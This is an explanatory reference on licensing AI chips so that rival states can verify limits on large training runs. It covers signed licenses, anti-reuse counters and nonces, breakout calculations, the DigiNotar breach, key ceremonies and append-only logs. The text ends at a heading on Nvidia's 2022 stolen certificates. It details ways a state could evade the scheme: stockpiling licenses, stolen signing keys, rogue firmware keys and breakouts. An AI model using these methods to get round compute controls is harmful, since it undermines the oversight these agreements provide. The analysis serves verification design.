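# Hardware licensing for AI chips: what a Verifier must know to trust that no unlicensed chips operate

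## Licenses for chips and the three things a Verifier must establish

Hardware licensing is a proposed way to control the specialized chips used to train and run AI. A chip built for licensing works at full capacity only while it holds a valid license, a short signed message that permits a limited amount of work or running time. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until a new license arrives. A license can also cover a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work as one unit. A government could use licensing to regulate its own companies or make smuggled chips useless, and the first detailed designs were meant for such purposes. It is harder for a state or company to use licensing to prove to a suspicious outsider that it is keeping an agreement.

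### Two states and a limit on training

Suppose two rival states agree to limit large-scale AI training, the computation that creates a model. Proposals usually express the limit in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would forbid training above 10^24 operations but still let chips run existing services such as ChatGPT. Its cap is the strictest of the four that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares; the other three range from 10^25 to 10^27. If the treaty body could not get enough assurance about what some chips were doing, their owner would have to power them off.

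Each state is now both a Prover, which must show that it is keeping the agreement, and a Verifier, which must judge from the available evidence whether the other side is keeping it.

Licensing suits this situation because it moves the check to before the computation happens, as Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). If the Prover's chips cannot run without licenses, and the Verifier has a copy of every license, the Verifier can add up the allowances to find the most computation those chips can have done. The total does not show what the computation was for, since a license for a given quantity of computation looks the same whether the chip uses it to train a new model or to answer questions with an old one. To enforce a cap on training, the two states would have to either issue so few licenses that they could not cover a forbidden training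 run, or add some other check on what the licensed chips were doing.

### Keys, signatures and signed reports

A license is a small file that someone could forge, so chips use public-key cryptography to check that it is genuine. The issuer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. The issuer computes a signature from the license and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that license. If a chip owner changes a single digit of the allowance, the check fails. The chip needs only the public key, stored where its owner cannot overwrite it.

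Signing usually involves a hash, a short string computed from a file of any length so that nobody can practically find a second file with the same string. Hashes are also useful between rivals, because a Prover can hand over the hash of a confidential record now and reveal the record, or a small sample of many such records, months later. The Verifier then recomputes the hash to check whether anyone has altered the record in the meantime. A military that did not want to disclose immediately which of its facilities had received licenses might accept this. A matching hash shows that the record is unchanged, but not that it was complete.

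Chips can also sign data, using a private key that the manufacturer places inside the device. This key and the circuitry that guards it are the root of trust, which every other security claim about the device depends on. In remote attestation, the device uses such a key to sign a report of the software it is running, including its firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. The Verifier can check this report remotely, without knowing where the chip is. The report matters for licensing because the firmware may be what checks for a license, and an owner who could replace it undetected could run the chip without one.

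The Verifier can trust a chip's signed reports only if the chip's embedded key stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can use a different machine to sign whatever report the Verifier hopes to receive. Harack and colleagues see serious open questions about the security of keys on chips, including recent ones from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. They add that Nvidia did not intend the protected-computing features of its Hopper chips, including the widely used H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state with the chips in its own buildings could mount such an attack.

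### The conditions and the sum

Cryptography can authenticate a license, but it cannot show the Verifier how many other licenses exist or whether any chips run without one. Harack and colleagues address both gaps in a footnote to their discussion of who should run the licensing system, meaning the people, machines and signing keys that issue licenses. If the Prover runs it, the Verifier must be "robustly sure that they are seeing every license issued", perhaps through a monitored boundary around the system. Whoever runs it, the Verifier must also be sure that the target hardware cannot operate secretly without a license.

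They attach the first condition only to a system in the Prover's hands, but a similar condition applies when the Verifier issues the licenses itself. The Verifier will then have its own records of the licenses, but those records are complete only while its private key stays secret. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, warns that a chip owner who obtained the issuer's key could produce licenses that every chip would accept as authentic. The Verifier would have no record of those licenses.

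The Verifier must also know that the list of target hardware is complete. Even if the lock on every listed chip worked perfectly, someone could still run a warehouse of unlisted chips, such as older ones without locks or new ones bought through a front company.

Put together, the ways in which the scheme can miss something form a sum:

**Unlicensed operation = work under unseen licenses + work on hardware whose lock has failed + work on chips never in the scheme**

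The sum is this reference's own framing. "Unlicensed operation" here means any work by relevant AI hardware that is not covered by a license the Verifier has seen, so a chip running on a genuine license that the Prover issued in secret counts as unlicensed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem somewhat differently, into the escape of monitored hardware from control, the tracking of new chips, and the search for hidden existing capacity. Unseen licenses and failed locks would both fall under escape in their scheme. They are worth keeping apart because they require very different evidence. The evidence about unseen licenses concerns keys, issuing machines and their operators, while the evidence about failed locks concerns the physical state of perhaps a million devices.

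None of the terms can be negative, so strong evidence on one cannot cancel weak evidence on another. The Verifier cannot measure any of the terms directly. At best, it can establish an upper limit on each, and its total uncertainty is the sum of those limits.

How tight the limits must be depends heavily on the cap. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. If the Prover could pool a thousand chips outside the scheme for one run, they would reach 10^24 operations in roughly a month. Eighty chips would take about a year. To reach a cap of 10^27, the thousand chips would need almost eighty years. A Verifier that could vouch for the locks on 99.9 percent of a million chips, leaving a thousand unaccounted for, would therefore have good reason to be reassured under a cap of 10^27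 but almost none under a cap of 10^24.

Chips outside the scheme may be far more numerous than that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest could be traced too, but that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. The number also depends on which chips the parties count as relevant. They might count only the newest AI chips, or include older generations, or even include graphics cards in gaming computers. A narrow definition makes the number outside the scheme look small partly by leaving hardware out of the count. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of the Prover's hardware and ask how much the remaining 20 percent should worry the Verifier. They give no general answer because it depends on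 why the states wanted the agreement.

### Why absence is hard to show

Each term of the sum is small only if something is absent, whether secret licenses, broken locks or undeclared chips. Absence is much harder to prove than presence. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as, Harack and colleagues remark, the established way to prove that one has a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To show that it lacks a capability, the state has to produce evidence about all the places where that capability might be. Similarly, the Prover can easily hand over a thousand licenses, but the Verifier still won't know whether there are others. And when a chip stops requesting licenses, somebody may have bypassed its lock, or the chip may have failed, as AI chips often do.

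Arms inspectors have long faced this problem. They start with declarations, which give them specific sites and objects to check, and search separately for anything undeclared. With computing hardware, a Verifier can go further because the supply is finite. The more of a state's chips the Verifier can account for, the fewer are left for hidden work. This is one reason to build an agreement around chips rather than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. This method fails if the Prover makes chips in secret, although a secret chip industry would draw money and skilled people away from the known one.

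A state cannot tell what a data center's chips are computing by watching from a distance. Satellite images can reveal roughly how large the building is, and other sources may indicate what hardware is inside, but the same hardware can train a forbidden model, serve a permitted one or simulate the climate. Watching from a distance was often enough during the Cold War, because missiles can be recognized by sight. According to Harack and colleagues, every nuclear arms control agreement before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on each side's own means of observation.

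Power measurements have the same problem. Large training runs draw high, sustained power, but so do simulations of molecules and financial markets. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Detection works better with data from inside a computing cluster. One set of classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though under cooperative conditions. According to Ansari, no one has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

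Facility size is also becoming a weaker clue, because newer training methods could let a developer spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Spies might supply some of the missing information, but a state cannot count on them year after year, and it may be unwilling to publish what they find for fear of exposing the source. Distant observation is still useful for testing whether the Prover's declarations are plausible, but it cannot establish that a particular computation did not take place.

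### Where the idea came from

The question in its present form goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which Shavit asked how a Prover could convince a Verifier that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. Shavit proposed a scheme without licenses, in which firmware would log what the chips did and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips, using a directory of chip owners to find out which chips existed. This scheme therefore already required knowing about every chip.

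Licensing entered the discussion in 2024 through two broad surveys of what hardware could do for AI policy: *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues for the RAND Corporation. Both proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip needs an up-to-date license but no permanent connection to the issuer. Kulp and colleagues divided the mechanism into the license, a meter that records use, and a throttle that cuts the chip's performance when the licensed allowance runs out. Within months, Petrie proposed a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly even to chips already sold.

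This early work was meant to help a regulator, above all the US government with its export controls, deny computing power to unapproved owners. Such a regulator signs the licenses itself and has little reason to doubt its own count. Between rival states, the issuer may be the party under suspicion, so the Verifier's ability to see every license becomes a separate condition. By 2025 the literature had moved toward this case. Harack and colleagues considered licensing systems run by the Prover, by the Verifier or by several parties jointly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. That processor could require a current license for certain computations, under rules that a group of states might set together.

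Chip licensing has a commercial precedent. In 2021 Intel unveiled a scheme, later named Intel On Demand, under which buyers of some server processors paid to switch on features already present in the silicon. Customers could unlock a feature permanently with one payment or pay according to use, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains. Many resented the scheme because they felt they were paying twice for the same hardware. Intel seems to have given it up. In November 2025 it archived the project's public code, and it also removed most of the documentation from its website. The scheme covered the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon processors but is missing from Xeon 6, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

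Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can ship processors with some functions that depend on a license, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Only the extra features were locked, so the processor did its ordinary work without a license. Intel had to guard against customers who wanted a free upgrade, and no outside party needed to know how many licenses it had issued.

No company appears to sell an AI chip today that stops working without a license of this kind. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) called research on licensing for AI hardware "nascent". A year later, Ansari wrote that hardware-based enforcement still did not exist in a form fit for governance, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Some of the components are already on the market. The H100 has counters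 that track its operations, and Nvidia's documentation describes a firmware check each time the chip starts.

Estimates of the remaining work differ widely, mostly because they concern products of different strength. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but would be open to physical attack. For mechanisms built into the chip, Aarne, Fist and Withers expected development to take 18 months to four years, and then four more years to pass before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The Verifier will later have to find any chips sold without a lock in the meantime by other means.

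## How a license is requested, used and renewed

The license in Petrie's 2024 design is a small file with four parts: the ID of the chip it is for, a license ID, a number of clock cycles, and the regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of a chip's circuits, and an AI chip goes through more than a billion each second. To apply, the owner sends the chips' device IDs to the regulator, perhaps just by email. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. After the regulator signs the licenses, the manufacturer can distribute them from servers it already runs.

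### From start-up to halt

When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine, then searches its memory for a usable license. The device ID in the license file must match the chip's own, and the license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number (not negative, for example). The signature must be valid for the file under the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it from alteration.

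If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computing. If one does, the chip records the license ID as used and only then adds the allowance to its meter, so an owner who cuts the power between the two steps loses the license instead of being able to use it twice. The chip then works normally until the meter reaches zero, when it halts and looks for another license. Ansari describes a milder variant from RAND, in which a chip with an expired license keeps running at 1 percent of its normal performance.

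Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip like the H100, running continuously at a realistic speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second, would use them up in about 6.8 days.

The device ID ties each license to one chip, so an owner can't run thousands of chips on one license unless they can rewrite the chips' IDs. The license ID prevents an owner from loading the same file into the same chip every week. The signature prevents anyone from forging a license or changing its other fields, as long as the regulator's signing key stays secret.

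### Two ways to prevent reuse

To reject an old license, the chip must remember the highest license ID it has used. That memory must survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory doesn't work because the owner can rewrite it. Even if the chip signed its record, the owner could save an old signed copy and restore it later.

Petrie proposes using fuses, tiny elements in the chip that can change state only once. O'Gara and colleagues describe the simplest way to count with them, which is to burn one fuse for each license. The count can then only go up, but the chip eventually runs out of fuses. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With weekly licenses, a hundred bits would last a little under two years. For them to last five years, each license would have to run for about 18 days.

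The other method uses a nonce, a random number that the chip generates for each request. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses this method in a design where thousands of small circuits across the chip each need their own license. Each circuit generates a 128-bit nonce, the owner passes it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. Once the circuit accepts the license, it uses a new nonce for the next request, so the old license no longer works. Petrie estimates the chance that a nonce ever matches one from an earlier license at about 10^-25.

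The nonce method needs far less permanent memory than a counter. The circuit has to hold 16 bytes while it waits for a reply, and it can safely lose them when the power goes off. Petrie calculates that a counter would need about 2,000 one-time bits in every circuit to handle daily licenses for five years, or nearly 44,000 for hourly licenses.

Each method also has a weak point. It is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound, and a biased one might repeat a number. Burning the one-time bits takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, so an attacker who disabled that supply might stop the count. Petrie would therefore put both kinds of circuit in each chip.

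### Isolated and connected sites

An issuer that knows the device ID can write counter-based licenses months in advance, but each nonce-based license requires the chip to send out a nonce first.

Besides offline licenses, Harack and colleagues describe online ones, which require a reliable connection between the chip and the issuer. Both kinds let the chip do its own counting. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, explicitly divides the work in the same way. An authority signs licenses in a slow online loop while the device meters its work in a fast local one, and no computation waits for the authority.

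Offline licenses suit air-gapped sites, which have no network link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a courier could carry the license in on a physical drive. If the chips use nonces, the courier must also carry data out. Petrie estimates that this takes about 10 kilobytes, enough for several hundred nonces, and acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centers may fear leaks. That fear is reasonable because a guard cannot tell a random nonce from encrypted data.

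Online licenses can be much shorter because a renewal takes seconds and the Verifier can learn of a missed one the same day. A license delivered by courier has to last at least until the next delivery, so if a drive arrives once a month, the chips need at least a month's allowance. The most secretive sites, such as military ones, are likely to rely on couriers and therefore to need the longest licenses, and the Verifier will probably know least about what happens there.

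### What the meter measures

An issuer could express the allowance in, for example, hours, clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or the volume of data a chip moves. The choice of unit affects how an owner can get more use out of a license and what the Verifier can infer from it.

An allowance measured in calendar time is the easiest to understand, and it runs out whether or not the chip is in use. It requires a clock that the owner cannot slow down and that keeps running when the chip is off. If the Verifier knows the chip's top speed, it can calculate the maximum number of operations the chip could have done in that time.

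Petrie chose clock cycles because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. An owner can make the license last longer by slowing the chip. At 1.2 billion cycles per second, the sample license would last 9.6 days. This gains no extra computation, since the chip does less each second. At an H100's peak of about 10^15 operations per second, the license covers at most 6 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^24 operations would need at least 1,700 such licenses.

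Real workloads run below that maximum by a large but varying amount. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives chip performance as 21 percent of peak in the main phase of training but only 8 percent in a later one, so an hour of the main phase contained about 2.6 times as many operations. If the Verifier assumes peak performance, it will overstate this developer's operations by a factor of about five or more. If it assumes typical performance, a cheater whose chips run unusually efficiently could exceed the cap without appearing to.

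Counting operations directly would avoid this problem and match the unit in which most proposals express their caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of floating-point operations. Such a meter is harder to secure, though. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset the operation counters on existing AI chips. The issuer would also have to decide which operations count. Chips have separate circuits for floating-point and integer arithmetic, and both can multiply the large grids of numbers that make up AI models. If the meter covered only the floating-point circuits, the owner could shift some work to the integer circuits.

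The meter does not show what the chips were used for, whatever unit it counts in. Data traffic between chips is slightly more informative, but O'Gara and colleagues associate heavy traffic with both training and running large models. The Verifier needs other evidence to learn the content of the work. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is for chips to send the Verifier certificates describing their workloads, and to lose some of their functions if they do not receive confirmation in time. Renewal then depends on a description of the work, and is useful to the Verifier only to the extent that the description is reliable.

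### Stockpiled licenses

An owner who expects the issuer to stop issuing licenses has a reason to stockpile them. In Petrie's 2024 design, the license file doesn't prevent this because it has no date. A chip will accept a license years later if the license's ID is still higher than the last one used.

Petrie's remedy is for the issuer to grant more licenses only after receiving a report, signed by the chip, showing that the chip has used the earlier ones. The owner could then hold only as many spare licenses as the issuer allowed.

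Harack and colleagues instead propose a challenge at renewal, in which the issuer sends the chip a string to encrypt with its private key and return. They say this would make it infeasible to request renewals early. But the exchange alone proves only that the chip was present and could answer, and a chip with six days left on its license could answer as well as one with six minutes left. The challenge prevents stockpiling only if the chip either cannot answer until its allowance is nearly gone or includes a signed meter reading in its reply. Both remedies also depend on the chip's private key staying secret.

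An expiry date would limit the damage even if the owner did stockpile licenses. The chip would need a real-time clock to enforce it, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

Nonces also help, since the issuer cannot sign a license for a nonce that the chip has not yet generated. But they do not completely solve the problem, because in Petrie's 2025 design each new license adds to whatever allowance remains, with no stated maximum. An owner whose every request succeeded could build up months of allowance inside the chip. To prevent this, the issuer would have to limit how often it grants licenses, or the chip's designers would have to cap how much allowance the chip can hold.

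### How far a breakout could get

In a breakout, the Prover stops cooperating and uses its chips as it likes until they halt. If the locks work, the most it can do is:

**Breakout chip-hours = number of chips × hours of allowance available to each**

If the Prover withdraws 10,000 chips just after renewing their weekly licenses, each chip can run for 168 hours, which gives 1.68 million chip-hours in total. If the Prover has stockpiled enough licenses for ten weeks, the total is 16.8 million. The last column of the table converts such totals into operations, assuming H100s that achieve 40 percent of their peak throughput.

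| Allowance available to each chip | Chip-hours for 10,000 chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 1 day | 240,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 1 week | 1.68 million | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 7.2 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 10 weeks | 16.8 million | 2.4 × 10^25 |

A week's allowance would let a group of chips this size exceed a cap of 10^24 operations, but a day's allowance would not. Even ten weeks' allowance would leave the Prover far below a cap of 10^27.

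According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100s, and training the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. A breakout with 10,000 H100s would supply 80 percent of the hours for the larger model in one week, and enough to train it eight times in ten weeks. The same chips could train the smaller model in about a day.

The Prover would need much less computing time if it already had a capable model and only wanted to modify it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a project that gave an existing model extensive further training. The recorded stages took about 53,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, not counting tests and discarded runs. Ten thousand of these chips could do that work in a little over five hours, so even daily licenses would not prevent such training.

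The formula counts only computation after the last renewal. The Verifier cannot tell from a license what the work is for, so the Prover could begin a forbidden run while still cooperating and break out only to finish it. Ten thousand H100s would need almost nine days to train the larger OpenAI model, but if they had already spent two days on it under ordinary licenses, they could finish in one more week. Short licenses limit how much the Prover can do after the Verifier discovers the run and stops renewals, so they work best alongside another check that might expose the run early.

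In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it shuts down, so a Prover that moved its chips to a hidden site would lose any allowance they had left. Under the 2024 design, the Prover could still bring unused license files and load them on arrival. A saved license would be useless under the nonce design if the chip no longer stored the matching nonce.

### The price of short licenses

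Judging by the table alone, the Verifier should insist on one-hour licenses, but the Prover would object that its data centers would then stop whenever they lost connection to the issuer for more than an hour. Chips on a large training job have to stay synchronized, so even a few without licenses could stall all the others.

Petrie's 2024 design would ideally let chips store several licenses to avoid such interruptions. The 2025 design calls for licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the owner could use any reserve meant for outages just as well in a breakout. Three days of spare allowance on 10,000 chips is 720,000 chip-hours. The parties therefore have to agree on one allowance that balances protection against outages with the risk of a breakout, and O'Gara and colleagues list the right allowance per license as an open question.

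Restarts are a reason to make licenses shorter. If a chip with a weekly license restarts on the second day, it loses five days of allowance, and the owner needs a replacement license. AI chips fail often enough that such requests would be routine, and a dishonest owner could request replacements for restarts that never happened. A shorter license reduces both the allowance lost in a restart and the allowance a false claim could gain.

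Shorter licenses also mean more work for the issuer. A million chips on weekly licenses would need fewer than two signatures per second, but on hourly licenses they would need almost 280. If each chip contained a thousand separately licensed circuits, the hourly licenses would require almost 280,000 signatures per second. The issuer would have to automate nearly all of its approvals, so a person would have little chance of noticing an odd request.

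Outages would be less disruptive if chips could do some work without a license. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing a basic set of safe actions, but the device would then have to recognize those actions, which a simple meter cannot do. RAND's 1 percent fallback avoids that problem but permanently leaves the Prover with some unlicensed computing power. Ten thousand chips with expired licenses would together be as fast as a hundred licensed ones, and if the Prover could pool them efficiently, they would reach 10^24 operations in under ten months.

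The chips depend on the issuer's continued existence, however long the licenses last. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, each of which would need guarding against theft.

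## Seeing every license that is issued

To add up the Prover's licenses, a Verifier must see all of them, including any the Prover would rather hide. A chip accepts any license whose signature matches a public key it holds, and it has no way to check whether an outsider has seen that license. The Verifier's count is therefore complete only if nobody has a second copy of the signing key, the chip accepts no other key, and everything signed with the key is in the record.

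These conditions can fail separately. Someone with a copy of the key can sign licenses on a laptop. The chips might also accept a second key, such as a test key that engineers forgot to remove or a spare that the manufacturer kept for emergencies. An issuer with a single well-guarded key can still sign a license, send it to a hidden site and delete the record of it.

The failures also differ in how much computation they could hide. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer would have to hide at least 1,700 weekly licenses to cover a training run of 10^24 operations, but anyone with a copied key could license every chip they control indefinitely. The Verifier's upper limit on work done under unseen licenses is therefore either close to zero or close to everything the Prover's chips can do.

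A chip can hold several keys without being less secure. In Petrie's 2025 design, many small circuits act as locks, and they could use different kinds of cryptography. The chip needs nearly all of its locks open, so a forger would need nearly all the keys. Some locks would use a secret key shared with the issuer instead of a public key, and anyone who kept a copy of that secret key when programming the chip could write licenses for that lock. The Verifier needs to know which keys, alone or together, are enough to run the chip, and who has ever held them.

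### DigiNotar, 2011

The web has relied on a similar arrangement for decades. A certificate authority signs certificates, which are files that tie a website's name to a public key, and browsers trust a site whose certificate carries such a signature. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated its collapse, published a full account in *Black Tulip* (2012).

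An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the part that held the signing servers on July 1, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10. DigiNotar found out on July 19, when it repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with its office records. The company revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew of and thought it had contained the problem. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

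DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. For weeks, attackers used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. On August 28 a Gmail user reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which checked Google's own certificates more strictly than the standard required. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates from log entries but could recover only 333 of them. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but at least one belonged to the Google certificate. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could verify the total, because the intruder had controlled all eight signing servers, which generally stored their own logs, and had deleted records. An intruder could also have copied the database and logs, signed more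 certificates, and then restored the copy to erase every trace, so even a clean log could not rule out further fraudulent certificates.

The intruder could use DigiNotar's private keys without stealing them. The company kept the keys in secure hardware, which would sign what a compromised server sent it while a key was active. Operators activated the keys with smartcards. Some keys must have been active continuously, because the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates. The secure hardware kept logs only briefly and lost them whenever it was switched off, and DigiNotar had ignored the manufacturer's advice to store them on a separate machine. The company also had no record of when staff had used the cards. Fox-IT could rule out misuse for only one group of keys, used for retail payments, because their smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in.

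DigiNotar assumed that its own records listed everything its keys had signed. A Verifier that relied on the Prover's database would be making the same assumption, even though the Prover has a motive to falsify that database. Proof that a key never left its hardware would not help much, since the hardware could have signed unrecorded licenses on request.

### Witnesses and counters

A safer scheme starts with a key ceremony, in which the issuer creates the key in front of witnesses from both sides. The issuer uses a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that can generate keys and sign with them without releasing them. The witnesses inspect the module and its software, disconnect it from every network, and have it generate a pair of keys with export of the private key disabled. The module outputs the public key, and everyone records its hash. Later, the Verifier can check that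 the chips contain this public key and no other. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has held such ceremonies since 2010 for the key at the top of that system, with outside witnesses and published recordings.

The witnesses can see the procedure, but not what happens inside the module. If someone has rigged its random number generator, the module may produce a key that an accomplice can guess. The parties could bring several modules, choose one at random and take some of the others apart. They would also have to agree on who handles the chosen module. Harack and colleagues point out that if each side tests hardware in its own closed facility, the other may fear the testers altered it there. They suggest a shared facility where both sides can inspect the hardware together.

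Once the key exists, the module can count its own signatures. Before each signature, it adds one to an internal counter that cannot go backward and includes the new number in the license. If the Verifier holds licenses 1 to 5,000 and then receives number 5,002, it knows license 5,001 is missing. The Verifier would not notice if the most recent licenses were missing, so it occasionally sends the module a fresh random number, which the module signs together with the current count. Many of the small security keys people use to log in to websites have a similar counter, which helps websites detect cloned keys.

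The license IDs in Petrie's 2024 design serve a different purpose and only have to increase, so a chip would accept the sequence 1, 2, 5. The Verifier needs numbers that run without gaps across all the licenses issued under a key, and the secure module has to assign them. Numbers assigned by ordinary software are weaker evidence. Fox-IT, for example, thought that DigiNotar's software might have been able to issue a second certificate with the same serial number as an earlier one.

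Backups make licenses harder to count because, if the issuer copies its key into a second module, that module has its own counter and can sign another license number 5,001. But without any backup, the loss of one module could eventually stop every chip. The issuer could instead give each spare module a different key and build the chips to accept any of the keys. The Verifier would then have to follow several counters, but a sealed spare whose counter was still at zero would have signed nothing.

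All of this depends on the module resisting attack, and the Prover may keep it in its own building. A state laboratory that extracted the key could sign licenses without advancing the counter. A monitored boundary around the issuing machines would let the Verifier also check what leaves them, but it would not catch licenses signed elsewhere with a stolen key.

### A log that reveals deletions

The Verifier can use a counter to learn how many licenses to expect. An append-only log, usually structured as a hash tree, stores the licenses themselves and makes later changes detectable.

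If a log holds eight licenses, the operator hashes each one, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. Repeating the step turns four hashes into two, and two into one, called the root. A change to any license would change the root. To prove that license 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for license 4, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for the group 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with license 3 and check that the result matches the root.

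The proof gets only one hash longer each time the log doubles in size. For a billion licenses it needs 30 hashes, which take up about a kilobyte. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new entries only at the end. An operator that had removed or altered an old entry could not produce this second proof.

Certificate Transparency applies this structure to the web. Engineers at Google developed it after the DigiNotar affair, and the first full specification appeared in 2013. Chrome has required it for newly issued public certificates since 2018. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. The authority includes these promises with the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Website owners, or companies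 working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

A dishonest log could keep two versions of its tree, showing the root of one to browsers and the root of the other to people looking for fraud. Many organizations watch the web's logs and can compare the roots they receive. An agreement between two states might have only one outside observer, the Verifier, so the log needs a stronger safeguard.

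### Chips that refuse unlogged licenses

One option is for each chip to require proof that the Verifier has seen its license:

1. The issuer signs a license and adds it to the log, and the log's operator calculates a new root.
2. The Verifier downloads the new entries, checks that they produce this root and that the old log is still intact, and then signs the root.
3. The issuer sends the chip the license, the signed root and the few hashes that connect them.
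4. The chip checks both signatures and recalculates the root. It adds the allowance to its meter only if everything matches.

This is stricter than the rule in browsers, which usually accept a log's promise instead of a proof because website operators want their certificates quickly. A chip with half a day of allowance left can wait several minutes. The Verifier has to download the entries before it signs, since a root is only a short string and might cover licenses that the Prover never hands over. The Verifier could also halt the Prover's chips by withholding its signature, so the parties might prefer a neutral witness.

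With this check in place, a thief who stole the license key would still need the key that signs the roots. DigiNotar used a similar rule in an emergency. Browsers could check a certificate's status with a DigiNotar server, which had been reporting every certificate as valid unless the company had revoked it. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to report only certificates on a list of known good ones as valid. For browsers that made this check, the change invalidated even the fraudulent certificates that nobody had discovered.

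The log would do little to expose a secret license unless chips rejected licenses that weren't logged. The attackers in Iran had to show their false Google certificate to hundreds of thousands of strangers, and eventually one of their browsers flagged it. A Prover can sign a secret license and load it into its own chip in its own building, where no outsider will encounter it. Searching the log won't reveal the license either, because it was never entered there.

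The evidence about licenses therefore depends partly on the evidence about locks. A chip with a working lock that requires proof of logging will reject an unlogged license. But if somebody has broken the lock, the chip may accept an unlogged license or run with no license, and the log will show no sign of it.

### The firmware key

In Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer's public key is part of the chip's firmware, and the chip accepts the firmware because the manufacturer signed it. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore produce a version without the license check. A less obvious version could keep the check but add a second public key. The chip would still request and use official licenses, but it would also accept licenses issued under the second key, which would not appear in any log. The Verifier therefore needs as much assurance about the firmware-signing key as about the license key.

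Petrie mentions that an attacker could steal the firmware key or get an employee of the manufacturer to create modified firmware. When one state is verifying another, the Prover's government could also order a manufacturer on its territory to sign modified firmware. Nvidia is an American company, so a Chinese Verifier checking American data centers would have to consider this possibility.

Old firmware is also a risk. A chip can store a minimum version number and refuse to run anything older, but it will run any official release at or above that minimum. If one of those releases has a flaw that lets the owner avoid the license check, it remains usable until the owner raises the minimum, which a cheating owner has no reason to do. Petrie proposes that each chip sign a report of its minimum version for the regulator. The Verifier needs those reports and a complete list of the firmware the manufacturer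 has signed.

A log could also hold this list. Manufacturers release firmware far less often than issuers sign licenses, so outside experts could examine each release before chips accepted it. The code that checks for proof of logging would have to be in a part of the chip that firmware cannot rewrite, or a malicious update could remove the check.

The 2025 design avoids some of the danger by building the license keys permanently into the circuits. A firmware update can't replace them, but this also means the manufacturer can't replace them if the matching private key leaks. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips so that one stolen key would expose only one batch.

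### Nvidia's stolen certificates, 2022

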